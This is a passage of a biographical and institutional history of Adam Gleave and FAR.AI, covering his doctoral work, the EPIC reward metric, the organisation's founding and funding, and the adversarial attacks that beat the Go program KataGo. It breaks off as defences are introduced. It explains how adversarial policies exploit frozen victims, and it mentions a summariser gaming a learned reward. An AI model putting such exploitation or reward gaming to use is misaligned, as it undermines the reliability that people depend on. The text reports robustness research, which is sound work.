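# Adam Gleave and the founding of FAR.AI

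## Gleave's doctoral research at Berkeley

FAR.AI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that researches AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm as they grow more capable. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-founded it in 2022 while finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked there at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One of FAR.AI's early results, an attack on a Go-playing program, is also a chapter of Gleave's thesis.

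Gleave was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, with Russell as his adviser, according to his curriculum vitae. He had previously studied computer science at Cambridge and then worked for most of a year at a quantitative hedge fund. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2022) credits the researcher Beth Barnes with persuading him to take AI safety seriously as a career, and thanks Russell for "an exceptional amount of freedom". He spent most of his first year reading and discussing research agendas, while many of his peers already had projects on the way to publication.

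His reasons for working on safety were fairly moderate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he complained that the field chased flashy results and neglected the reliability that engineers in other disciplines insist on. He estimated about a 10% chance that the safety problem was so hard that probably nothing would help, and a 20 to 30% chance that researchers would solve it by default. He assigned the remaining probability to cases where the work might make a difference.

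Nearly all of his research concerned reinforcement learning, which means training a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the program observes the state *s* of its environment and takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that step. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1.

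The thesis has two parts, one for each way a program of this kind can go wrong. The reward function may fail to express what people want, or it may be right but the policy may still fail in situations that training did not cover. Gleave illustrates the first failure with an earlier experiment on summarising articles, in which researchers optimised a learned reward function too hard and the program produced gibberish that scored very well. His example of the second is driving. In 1995 an autonomous vehicle crossed the United States with 96% of the steering automated, yet nearly three decades and billions of dollars later, companies had only begun limited commercial service.

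### Adversarial policies

Gleave published his work on reliability first, and he calls it his best-known. Researchers already knew that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and some had applied this to reinforcement learning by altering the images that a program receives. Gleave thought this gave the attacker an unrealistic power. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit the pixels in its camera. Gleave told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in December 2020 that anyone who can write arbitrary noise into a robot's sensors has much easier ways to break the robot.

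In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied an attacker that can influence its victim, the program under attack, only through its moves in a two-player game. The attacker controls one player, has the same moves as any ordinary opponent, and can play against the victim as often as it likes. It cannot alter the victim or the victim's inputs, or inspect the victim's neural network.

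The attack takes an already trained victim and freezes its policy. Because the victim no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, so the two-player game becomes a one-player problem. The attacker then trains a new policy from a random starting point by standard reinforcement learning. The only reward comes at the end of each game, and it is positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The resulting adversarial policy is good at making that particular victim fail, but not necessarily at anything else.

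Freezing the victim is fairly realistic, because operators of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then leave it unchanged so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. But it still gives the attacker a large advantage. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the victims, because someone who could wipe his memory after every chess game and try again would probably find a way to make him blunder too.

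The victims came from a team at OpenAI, which had trained them by self-play, that is, by having programs play against copies or earlier versions of their opponents. They controlled simulated robots in four games:

- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to get past a blocker.
- In *Kick and Defend*, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids wrestle.
- In *Sumo Ants*, two four-legged robots do the same.

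The OpenAI team had trained the victims for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The table shows how often each victim lost to the adversary trained against it and to the best ordinary self-play opponent.

| Game | Victim | Lost to its adversary | Lost to best ordinary opponent |
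|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | runner | 86% | 47% |
| Kick and Defend | kicker 1 | 79% | 90% |
| Kick and Defend | kicker 2 | 93% | 80% |
| Kick and Defend | kicker 3 | 84% | 66% |
| Sumo Humans | wrestler 1 | 88% | 80% |
| Sumo Humans | wrestler 2 | 62% | 71% |
| Sumo Humans | wrestler 3 | 45% | 57% |
| Sumo Ants | four wrestlers | 6–11% | 42–48% |

These figures are more mixed than the paper's reputation suggests. The adversaries also won in odd ways. The blocker in *You Shall Not Pass* never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper also lay on the ground and didn't try to block the ball. In sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and the first victim usually fell while trying to tackle it.

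Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would be enough to win, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. These opponents won 30 to 50% of the time in *Kick and Defend*, where a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, but almost never in the other games.

In a second test, the researchers blinded the runner by changing only its readings of the opponent's position, which they replaced with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner lost 78% of its games against an ordinary blocker, up from 47% when it could see, but it won 99% against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw of it, not by getting in the runner's way. The three policies also form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors: the adversary beats the normal runner, the blinded runner beats the adversary, and the normal runner does better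 than the blinded one against ordinary opponents. This is a difficulty for self-play, which works best when beating the current opponent also means being stronger against all the others.

The failure against the ants fits the same explanation. An adversary controlling an ant can manipulate 15 numbers in the victim's observations through its joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But four-legged robots are also harder to knock off balance, and Gleave conceded to Filan that the experiment could not separate the two causes.

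Gleave and colleagues argue that self-play should have protected the runner even against an opponent trained solely to beat a frozen copy of it. Idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing its own policy. The runner and its training partner had clearly not reached one, and no standard evaluation had revealed this. When the researchers retrained the runner against its adversary, that adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first originally had. The new adversary had to use a different method, lying down to trip the runner. In later work for the thesis, Gleave found that training a defender against a population of opponents increased the training an attack required but did not prevent it. In one simple game, the attacker then needed about as much training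 as the defender had received.

A harder objection is that the victims were weak players. They were state of the art for simulated robots but still well below human performance, and a glitch in a program of that standard may be little evidence of a flaw in a better one. Gleave acknowledged this himself, telling Filan that his victims were "not about to win the World Cup". He named AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten top professionals, as the kind of target he would like to try. He expected a bare neural network to be vulnerable, and a program that also searches several moves ahead to be much harder to beat. The robot experiments could not settle the question, and Gleave addressed it in the Go chapter of his thesis, on the program KataGo.

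### Comparing reward functions

The other half of the thesis concerns reward learning, which means inferring the reward function from human demonstrations or judgements instead of writing it by hand. Researchers usually evaluated the inferred function indirectly, by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaved.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, pointed out that this check can mislead. A policy can behave badly because of its training even when the reward function is right, and it can behave well even when the reward function is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the program has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. The error will go unnoticed as long as A is available. Without A, the program will pursue C, the user's least preferred outcome.

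Comparing the two functions number by number does not work either, because very different functions can lead to the same best policy. Doubling every reward does not change the best policy. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step. Over a long run these additions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. A useful distance should be zero between any two functions that differ only in these ways.

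The measure that Gleave and his co-authors proposed, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), gets there in two steps. The first rewrites each function in a canonical form that removes the shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E stands for an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn at random. Raising the potential of a state shifts the reward for a step and shifts these averages by the opposite amount. The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical functions over a sample of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

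D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling drops out here. The distance runs from 0, for equivalent functions, to 1.

A small example shows both steps. The environment has two states, A and B, and the action does not affect the reward. All transitions are sampled equally, and γ = 0.5. The function R₁ gives a reward of 1 for arriving in B and 0 otherwise. R₂ is twice R₁ plus shaping from a potential of 0 in A and 4 in B.

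| | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R₂ | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| C(R₁) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C(R₂) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

R₂ looks like a different task from R₁, because it gives no reward for staying in B and heavily penalises leaving. R₂ averages 2 over steps that start in A, −2 over steps that start in B, and 0 overall, so its canonicalised entry for A→B is 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0 = 1. The other three entries are calculated the same way. C(R₂) is exactly twice C(R₁), so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Without canonicalisation, the correlation would have been about 0.71 and the distance 0.38, even though the same behaviour is optimal under both functions. Between R₁ and −R₁, which rewards avoiding B, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

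The distance also comes with a guarantee. Regret is the return that a program loses, by the standard of the true function R₁, when it follows the policy that is best for some other function R₂. Gleave and colleagues proved that in a finite environment

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R₁‖ D(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K is large when the two best policies often make transitions that the sample seldom contains. The bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested, provided the sample covers what happens there.

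EPIC's experimental results roughly matched the theory. On a task in which a point moves along a line, it gave distances of less than 0.001 between equivalent reward functions, while two simpler measures that the researchers devised for comparison gave 0.56 and 0.58. They then tried four reward-learning methods in a maze. Two produced functions at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on these did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. The other two produced functions at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on these did badly. The researchers found the same pattern in a second maze, with the wall moved, that they had not used for reward learning.

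EPIC's weakness is that its results depend on which transitions are sampled. The researchers showed this with a function called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. When they sampled transitions from random wandering, EPIC put Mirage only 0.017 from the true reward. With transitions from an expert, the distance was practically zero, since an expert never goes near the spot. Only a mixture of the two gave a distance of 0.4. Policies trained on Mirage failed badly. Any test that treats the reward function as a black box has this limit, but it is especially worrying in a safety check, where rare situations are the ones that matter.

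Gleave also tried to make learned reward functions readable by searching for the simplest equivalent of each one. This recovered clean patterns from rewards that the researchers had disguised with shaping. Many learned functions stayed noisy, which suggests they were wrong, not just complicated.

### What STARC corrected

Three years later Gleave co-authored *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which criticized EPIC's theory. *STARC* objected first that EPIC's regret bound compares the loss with the size of the numbers in the reward function, which can be huge even when the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny. A loss that is negligible by that measure may be nearly as large as the whole gap. EPIC guarantees no upper limit on regret relative to that gap.

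The problem arises because EPIC counts some differences between reward functions that don't affect how they rank policies. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so switching between them doesn't change the ranking of policies, but EPIC still counts the difference. Two reward functions could therefore share a large component that always averages to zero, while the small component that determines behaviour is exactly opposite in each. Their correlation would be close to 1 and their EPIC distance close to 0, although the best policy for one is the worst for the other. The opposite error is also possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance.

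Their replacement, a family of measures called STARC, also removes this equivalence. For finite environments, they proved upper and lower bounds showing that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. They also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.856 for a STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC, a real but modest improvement.

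The drawback is that a STARC distance depends on how the environment behaves, whereas Gleave had designed EPIC to work without that knowledge. Skalse and his co-authors do not consider this a serious limitation, since one can sample from the environment where the program will run. EPIC is still somewhat useful for deployments that nobody can yet simulate, although its guarantee is weaker than its first paper implied.

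EPIC was partly a product of CHAI, but it grew out of an internship at the AI company DeepMind, where Gleave worked with the researcher Jan Leike from May to October 2019. In his thesis, Gleave thanks Leike for urging him to persist after a run of disappointing results. Russell and DeepMind's Shane Legg were co-authors, and Leike had moved to OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. The adversarial policies paper had six authors, who all gave Berkeley as their affiliation, though the victim policies came from OpenAI. By the time STARC appeared, Gleave listed FAR as his affiliation.

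## How the organisation was set up

Gleave started FAR because he thought that some promising safety research was too big for universities and too speculative for AI companies. He explained this in *Exploitable by Default*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did most of the major safety work, he said, but they concentrated on their current models, and it was unclear whether their methods would still work on much more advanced ones. Academics explored a wider range of ideas but struggled to get beyond a toy prototype. The projects in between needed "a few engineers working for a year" and modest computing power to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. FAR or an AI company could then expand it.

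Gleave called this the original vision, but he and his colleagues gave a somewhat different reason when they launched the organisation as the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) in July 2022. They wrote in the launch post that many academic and independent researchers wanted to work with more people but had no good way to recruit them and no institution to employ them through. They also wrote that many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety had no stepping stone into the field. The founders did not complain about what AI companies were researching.

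The launch post is about a shortage of staff, while the interview is about which research gets done. The two accounts are compatible, since a doctoral student who cannot hire engineers will rarely get beyond a prototype. The emphasis shifted as FAR went from lending engineers to other researchers to running its own projects. In October 2023, the AGI Show episode *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)* introduced FAR's work as research "too resource-intensive for academia but not ready for commercialisation".

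### Four possible founding dates

FAR received funding before its public launch. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, recommended giving $425,800 to the Fund for Alignment Research, and identified Ethan Perez as its leader. Perez, who was finishing a doctorate at New York University, planned to hire and supervise four engineers for projects on misalignment in language models, the problem of models pursuing something other than what people want. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $463,693 over 18 months for projects that Perez led on the same subject. It did not mention Gleave or CHAI in either grant description. It may have written the first description after making the grant, so the name "Fund for Alignment Research" may not have been in use in October 2021.

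Gleave's curriculum vitae lists him as chief executive and co-founder from January 2022. That month he stopped working as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund where he and a few colleagues had directed more than $6 million in grants since early 2020. He therefore had experience of the field as both a researcher and a grant-maker.

The launch post followed in July 2022 and named four leaders, all researchers: Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi. Perez had just graduated, Gleave and Emmons were doctoral students at Berkeley, and Shi was one at Columbia University. FAR.AI now treats this month as its beginning, but the organisation was already running. In *Operations Manager*, a job advert from the same month, FAR reported having the equivalent of six full-time staff.

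FAR.AI was not yet a separate legal entity. According to its page *We are committed to transparency*, it spent most of 2022 as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, an established charity. This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, lets a new project receive donations through a charity that holds the money and takes legal responsibility for it. FAR.AI could start quickly, but it had to send its invoices to the sponsor and could not hire employees directly. It offered its first operations manager a contractor's role at $40 to $75 an hour, with the possibility of a normal job once FAR.AI became independent.

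FAR incorporated as a separate non-profit in October 2022, and its later tax returns give 2022 as the year of formation. Four events within a year could reasonably count as its starting point: the first grant, Gleave's appointment, the public launch and the incorporation. The choice affects who counts as a founder, because Perez was prominent at the beginning of that period and Gleave by the end.

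### A technical team as a service

FAR first planned to recruit and train engineers, then assign them to safety projects designed and led by outside researchers. Research engineers would get contracts of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour. FAR also wanted freelance writers and designers who could explain the results. The researchers would pay nothing at first, because FAR had general funding from donors. It planned to charge heavy users at cost later, and they could pay from their own grants.

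The founders compared FAR with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that provides administrative help to university research groups. For example, BERI employs Stuart Russell's executive assistant at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to the center's *Our People* page. FAR expected to support many of the same researchers, but described BERI's product as "operations as a service" and its own as "a technical team as a service". BERI mostly hired people its partners had asked for, whereas FAR would choose and manage its own team. BERI also worked mainly with whole laboratories, and FAR with individuals.

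FAR also intended to be more selective, favouring the projects it considered most promising if researchers wanted more help than it could give. So even the original model involved judging research, much as a funder does, as well as filling vacancies.

In practice, FAR's first clients were its own leaders. It was mainly supporting the work of Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi, and was trying out collaborations with the groups of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge. It described this as a test of the model, with four researchers whose needs differed enough to show what worked. It hoped to add more partners within three to six months and thought it could eventually grow at least tenfold. The arrangement also meant that FAR could become an ordinary research institute just by keeping its engineers and no longer looking for outside clients.

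Gleave had thought from early on that FAR might eventually bring some or all of the research leads in-house, and that is roughly what happened. In its end-of-year report, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), FAR.AI wrote that it did most of its research itself, although it still collaborated often with people elsewhere. It now called itself an incubator and accelerator that would explore several research directions on a small scale and expand the best ones. It said it chose projects that were too large for individual researchers and did not suit the interests of for-profit companies, which was closer to Gleave's later account.

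FAR.AI continued some of the service work in another form. In 2024 it gave $1.46 million in research grants and offered outside researchers mentoring and operational support, according to the tax return reproduced by Siviq, a website that compiles non-profit filings. It also employed a director for a project it was sponsoring. FAR.AI had left its own fiscal sponsor two years earlier and was now providing the kind of administrative help it had once distinguished from its own business.

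### Karl Berzins and the title of co-founder

FAR.AI now lists two co-founders, Gleave and Karl Berzins, its president. Berzins came from business rather than research. According to his FAR.AI profile, *Karl Berzins*, he had been head of strategy and acting chief operating officer at Advanced Navigation, an Australian maker of robotics and navigation systems. Before that he was chief of staff at a software company in Berlin and spent three years in management at Swire. He has degrees in engineering and commerce from the University of New South Wales.

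His name does not appear in the launch post. At that point FAR had no operations staff, and its leaders shared recruitment, accounts and purchasing with other members of the team. They were looking for an operations manager, who would be the first person to do this work full time. Josh Jacobson then served as interim chief operating officer in 2022 and early 2023 and stayed on as an adviser, according to his profile, *Josh Jacobson*.

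FAR.AI does not give a date for Berzins's arrival, but he probably took over from Jacobson in early 2023. Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC*, another compilation of tax data, shows that FAR.AI paid him $161,068 for 2023, more than it paid Gleave, and about $183,000 the following year. The 2023 figure is therefore consistent with most or all of a year's work. He may have joined in some capacity before that. By December 2023 he was chief operating officer, and FAR.AI named him and Gleave as its heads.

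He held that post until at least August 2025, when FAR.AI advertised for a replacement because he was moving to the new role of president. His job had grown by then. According to the advert, *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*, the new officer would be responsible for finance, staff, legal matters, risk and office space, with an annual budget of more than $10 million. Berzins has also joined the board, which in 2024 consisted of Gleave and two independent members.

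Whether Berzins was a founder depends on what FAR.AI means by the word. FAR.AI dates its founding to July 2022, when four other people led it and its public material did not mention him. The title "co-founder" makes more sense if it refers to building the independent charity, which was only a few months old when he probably took charge of its operations. Organisations often use the title this loosely, so it does not show that Berzins and Gleave started FAR together.

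Scott Emmons also "cofounded FAR.AI" and served as a research adviser, according to FAR.AI's profile *Scott Emmons*. He gives the same account in *Scott Emmons*, his biography for MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. When FAR.AI wrote in 2025 of "our two co-founders", it was apparently counting only those who still worked there.

Judging by the documents, Perez has at least as good a claim. He led the work that FAR's earliest known grant supported, and FAR listed him first among its leaders. FAR.AI's current team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, omits him and Emmons and lists Shi as an outside collaborator. Of the four people who led the launch, only Gleave is still on the staff.

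### How far FAR was a CHAI spinout

A "spinout" is usually an organisation that another institution helped to create, for example by transferring staff, money or intellectual property to it. FAR had close ties to CHAI, but they were mostly personal and intellectual.

Two of FAR's four original leaders, Gleave and Emmons, were CHAI doctoral students whom Russell advised. They brought some of CHAI's research with them. FAR's launch post offered new engineers three areas to choose from, and two of these, reward learning and adversarial robustness, were the two halves of Gleave's thesis. Russell co-authored some of FAR's early work. Gleave and Emmons both co-authored one project, a software package for learning from human demonstrations, and its code was stored in CHAI's online repository.

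These ties continued after the launch. Gleave helped organise CHAI's annual workshop in 2022 and 2023. Lawrence Chan, another of Russell's doctoral students, joined FAR.AI's board, and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, is the only adviser on its team page. FAR.AI also hired people from CHAI, including Vael Gates, who became its head of community, and the researcher Ben Plaut.

Several facts weigh against calling FAR a spinout of CHAI. The other two leaders, Perez and Shi, came from universities in New York, and Berzins had no apparent connection with CHAI. FAR's earliest known grant was for Perez's research on language models. It came from Open Philanthropy, which had also awarded Gleave a fellowship during his doctorate. Players Philanthropy Fund, not the University of California, provided FAR's legal home.

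CHAI lists Gleave among its alumni as "Founder at FAR AI", just as it lists other former students' jobs at universities and AI companies. It does not claim to have created FAR.AI. In his biography for the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave* page, Gleave mentions CHAI only as the place where he did his doctorate, and describes FAR.AI as a non-profit that he co-founded.

CHAI students co-founded FAR, but calling it a "spinout" overstates CHAI's role. In 2022 FAR was an alliance of researchers from three universities. Once Perez and Shi were no longer leading it, the remaining research leader was Gleave, who had spent his whole doctorate at CHAI, so FAR.AI's origins came to look more closely tied to CHAI than they were.

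### Growth since 2023

FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff in December 2023, including five researchers and engineers. It wanted to hire up to five more technical staff in the following year but had secured enough money for only one or two. By August 2025 it had more than 25 staff in total. Its team page listed 51 people in late November 2026, including 25 in the technical section, which includes some managers and infrastructure engineers.

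FAR.AI's income grew faster than its staff. Tax returns show revenue of $1.5 million for 2022, $8.1 million for 2023 and $24.3 million for 2024. Its expenses in 2024 were $8.6 million, and it finished the year with net assets of $22.5 million. Donors had restricted how or when FAR.AI could use about two-thirds of that sum.

In January 2026, FAR.AI announced commitments of more than $30 million, all secured during 2025. The main supporters included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI planned to use the money to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30 within a year, and to start a group working on technical questions in AI governance.

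FAR.AI presented this range of funders as a source of independence, but the money may be more concentrated than the list suggests. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which draws on US tax filings, records $15.4 million in grants to FAR.AI for 2025, and $14.4 million of that came through the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust distributes money on behalf of other donors, so the record does not show how many people or foundations provided it. The record is also incomplete, and some of the commitments will be paid in later years.

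AI companies sometimes pay FAR.AI to test their systems. FAR.AI limits income from for-profit developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of its annual revenue. In 2024 its earned income from all sources was $429,000, less than 2% of its revenue.

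## The first research agenda and the attack on KataGo

The first research agenda of the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) combined Gleave's interests with those of Ethan Perez. Reward learning and robustness continued the two halves of Gleave's thesis, while the work on language models was Perez's. Perez's side was further ahead at the launch in July 2022, when FAR already had a new training method and a public contest for language models. FAR mentioned the Go program KataGo only as an example of a system that new engineers might attack.

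### Language models and reward learning

The training method was an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people typically choose the better of two outputs. That choice gives little information about what was wrong with the other one. FAR's researchers instead had people write criticism of the model's output. The model then rewrote its output to follow the criticism, and the researchers trained it on the improved versions.

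This only works if the model can follow the criticism. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the researchers tested this by asking models to remove up to three specific words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive ones. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. The result was the same in the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), so the researchers used only models of that size in the rest of their experiments.

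The contest was the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) presented 11 datasets of such tasks and suggested four causes. Large models may repeat memorised text instead of following instructions, imitate bad patterns in their training data, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or generalise wrongly from correct but misleading examples.

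*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task of the last kind, called hindsight neglect. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the prompt's examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The test question describes a bet whose outcome went against the odds, so a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes gets it wrong.

The contest's results were a poor guide to how even larger models would perform. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered on six of the 11 tasks once models were big enough. But *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models still do worse than smaller ones. The prize also inspired *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which presents tasks on which models do worse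 the longer they reason.

FAR's work on reward learning included *imitation*, a software package in CHAI's online repository. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) presented seven algorithms in a common format: three that imitate demonstrations, three that infer the reward function behind them, and one that learns from people's comparisons. They checked the programs against published results and wrote automated tests covering 98% of the code. Six of the ten authors gave FAR as an affiliation, six gave Berkeley, and three of these gave both, so FAR's engineers were in effect working on a CHAI project.

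*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) added to Gleave's case against judging a reward function by the policy trained alongside it. The paper showed on simulated control tasks that the same function may fail to train a new policy from scratch, and studied the problem further in small environments. Gleave provided the initial ideas, but the project was a CHAI internship funded by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

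### How the attack on KataGo worked

Gleave's robot experiments had left open whether adversarial policies could also beat strong programs. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it much as Gleave had attacked the robots.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

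KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and gives each possible move a probability. The search uses these numbers to build a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. When it is KataGo's turn at a position *x* in the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α π(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

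V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored after that move, and π(c) is the network's probability for it. S is the number of positions explored from a given point onwards, and α sets how much the search favours exploration. The second term shrinks as the search explores a move, so the search also tries promising moves that it has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo. KataGo usually plays the move that the search has explored most.

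Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and becomes superhuman at about 128 visits.

The researchers froze KataGo and trained a smaller network, the adversary, against it from a random starting point. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. A new network would lose every game against the full program, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo. The researchers moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games, and later gradually increased KataGo's search.

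The adversary also searches, so it has to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent, but the adversary's network would mispredict KataGo's moves. Wang and colleagues therefore had the adversary run the position through KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn in the search tree, and pick a move according to the resulting probabilities. An attacker can do this with any program it can run, even without seeing the network's weights.

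This shortcut underestimates KataGo because it leaves out KataGo's own search. A more accurate version ran that search in full at each of these points and won every test game against KataGo at up to 128 visits. But it multiplied the computation needed by the number of visits, so the researchers used the shortcut for most of their results.

### The passing attack

The first adversary made KataGo pass too soon. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, so it lost.

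KataGo won only three of a sample of 250 games, although in every game its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Critics objected that the attack exploited a scoring rule. Human players usually finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them. By that standard KataGo had already won, and it might have passed as a human would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had set KataGo to play by the computer rules and turned off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo's network takes the rules as an input, and no other set of rules had been more common in its training, so it had lost under rules it was trained to use.

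The reply is convincing, but the flaw was easy to overcome. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used only 8 search visits per move. A simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing until it had only pointless moves left defeated the adversary completely.

The attack in Gleave's thesis is the passing attack, which won 80% of games against KataGo at 32 visits and under 10% at 128. He wrote that the team lacked the computing power to train a new adversary against KataGo with search. The final version of the paper, from July 2023, includes that experiment. Its much higher win rates against KataGo with search come from a different attack.

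### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary won by capturing stones. It places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. A human would easily spot the trap. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

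This attack does not depend on how players count dead stones, and it also works against KataGo without the patch. The final win rates against the unpatched program were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 and 25 games. An earlier cyclic adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits, won about 73% of games against the patched program at 2,048 visits. The researchers then continued its training against up to 131,072 visits. Training the final adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

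Gleave had expected search to make a Go program much harder to beat. More search did help, but too slowly to be a practical defence. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions where it had made a losing move at 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

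The adversary is a bad Go player. Wang and colleagues let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a novice rank of about 17 kyu. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle like the one in the robot games.

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, provided stronger evidence that the strategy transferred to other programs. He learned it and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and he also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

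The problem therefore goes beyond one program's code. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues had separately trained an attacker against a private copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo largely follows. Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 65% of games at 800 visits.

The Go paper is the clearest example of joint work between FAR and researchers connected to CHAI. Five of its 11 authors listed FAR as an affiliation and five listed Berkeley; Gleave listed both. Michael Dennis of Berkeley had constructed a board position that KataGo misjudged, which inspired the project, and his colleague Yawen Duan ran some of the first experiments. Stuart Russell and Sergey Levine, also of Berkeley, gave guidance. Tony Wang of MIT invented the adversary's main search method. FAR's staff built the patch and tested the attack on other programs, and Gleave managed the project and wrote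 most of the paper.

The acknowledgements name no funder. FAR presumably paid its own engineers, since it had advertised for people to work on KataGo, but it is unclear who paid for the computing.

### Three attempts at a defence

This kind of flaw should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules are simple and the program is already superhuman. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

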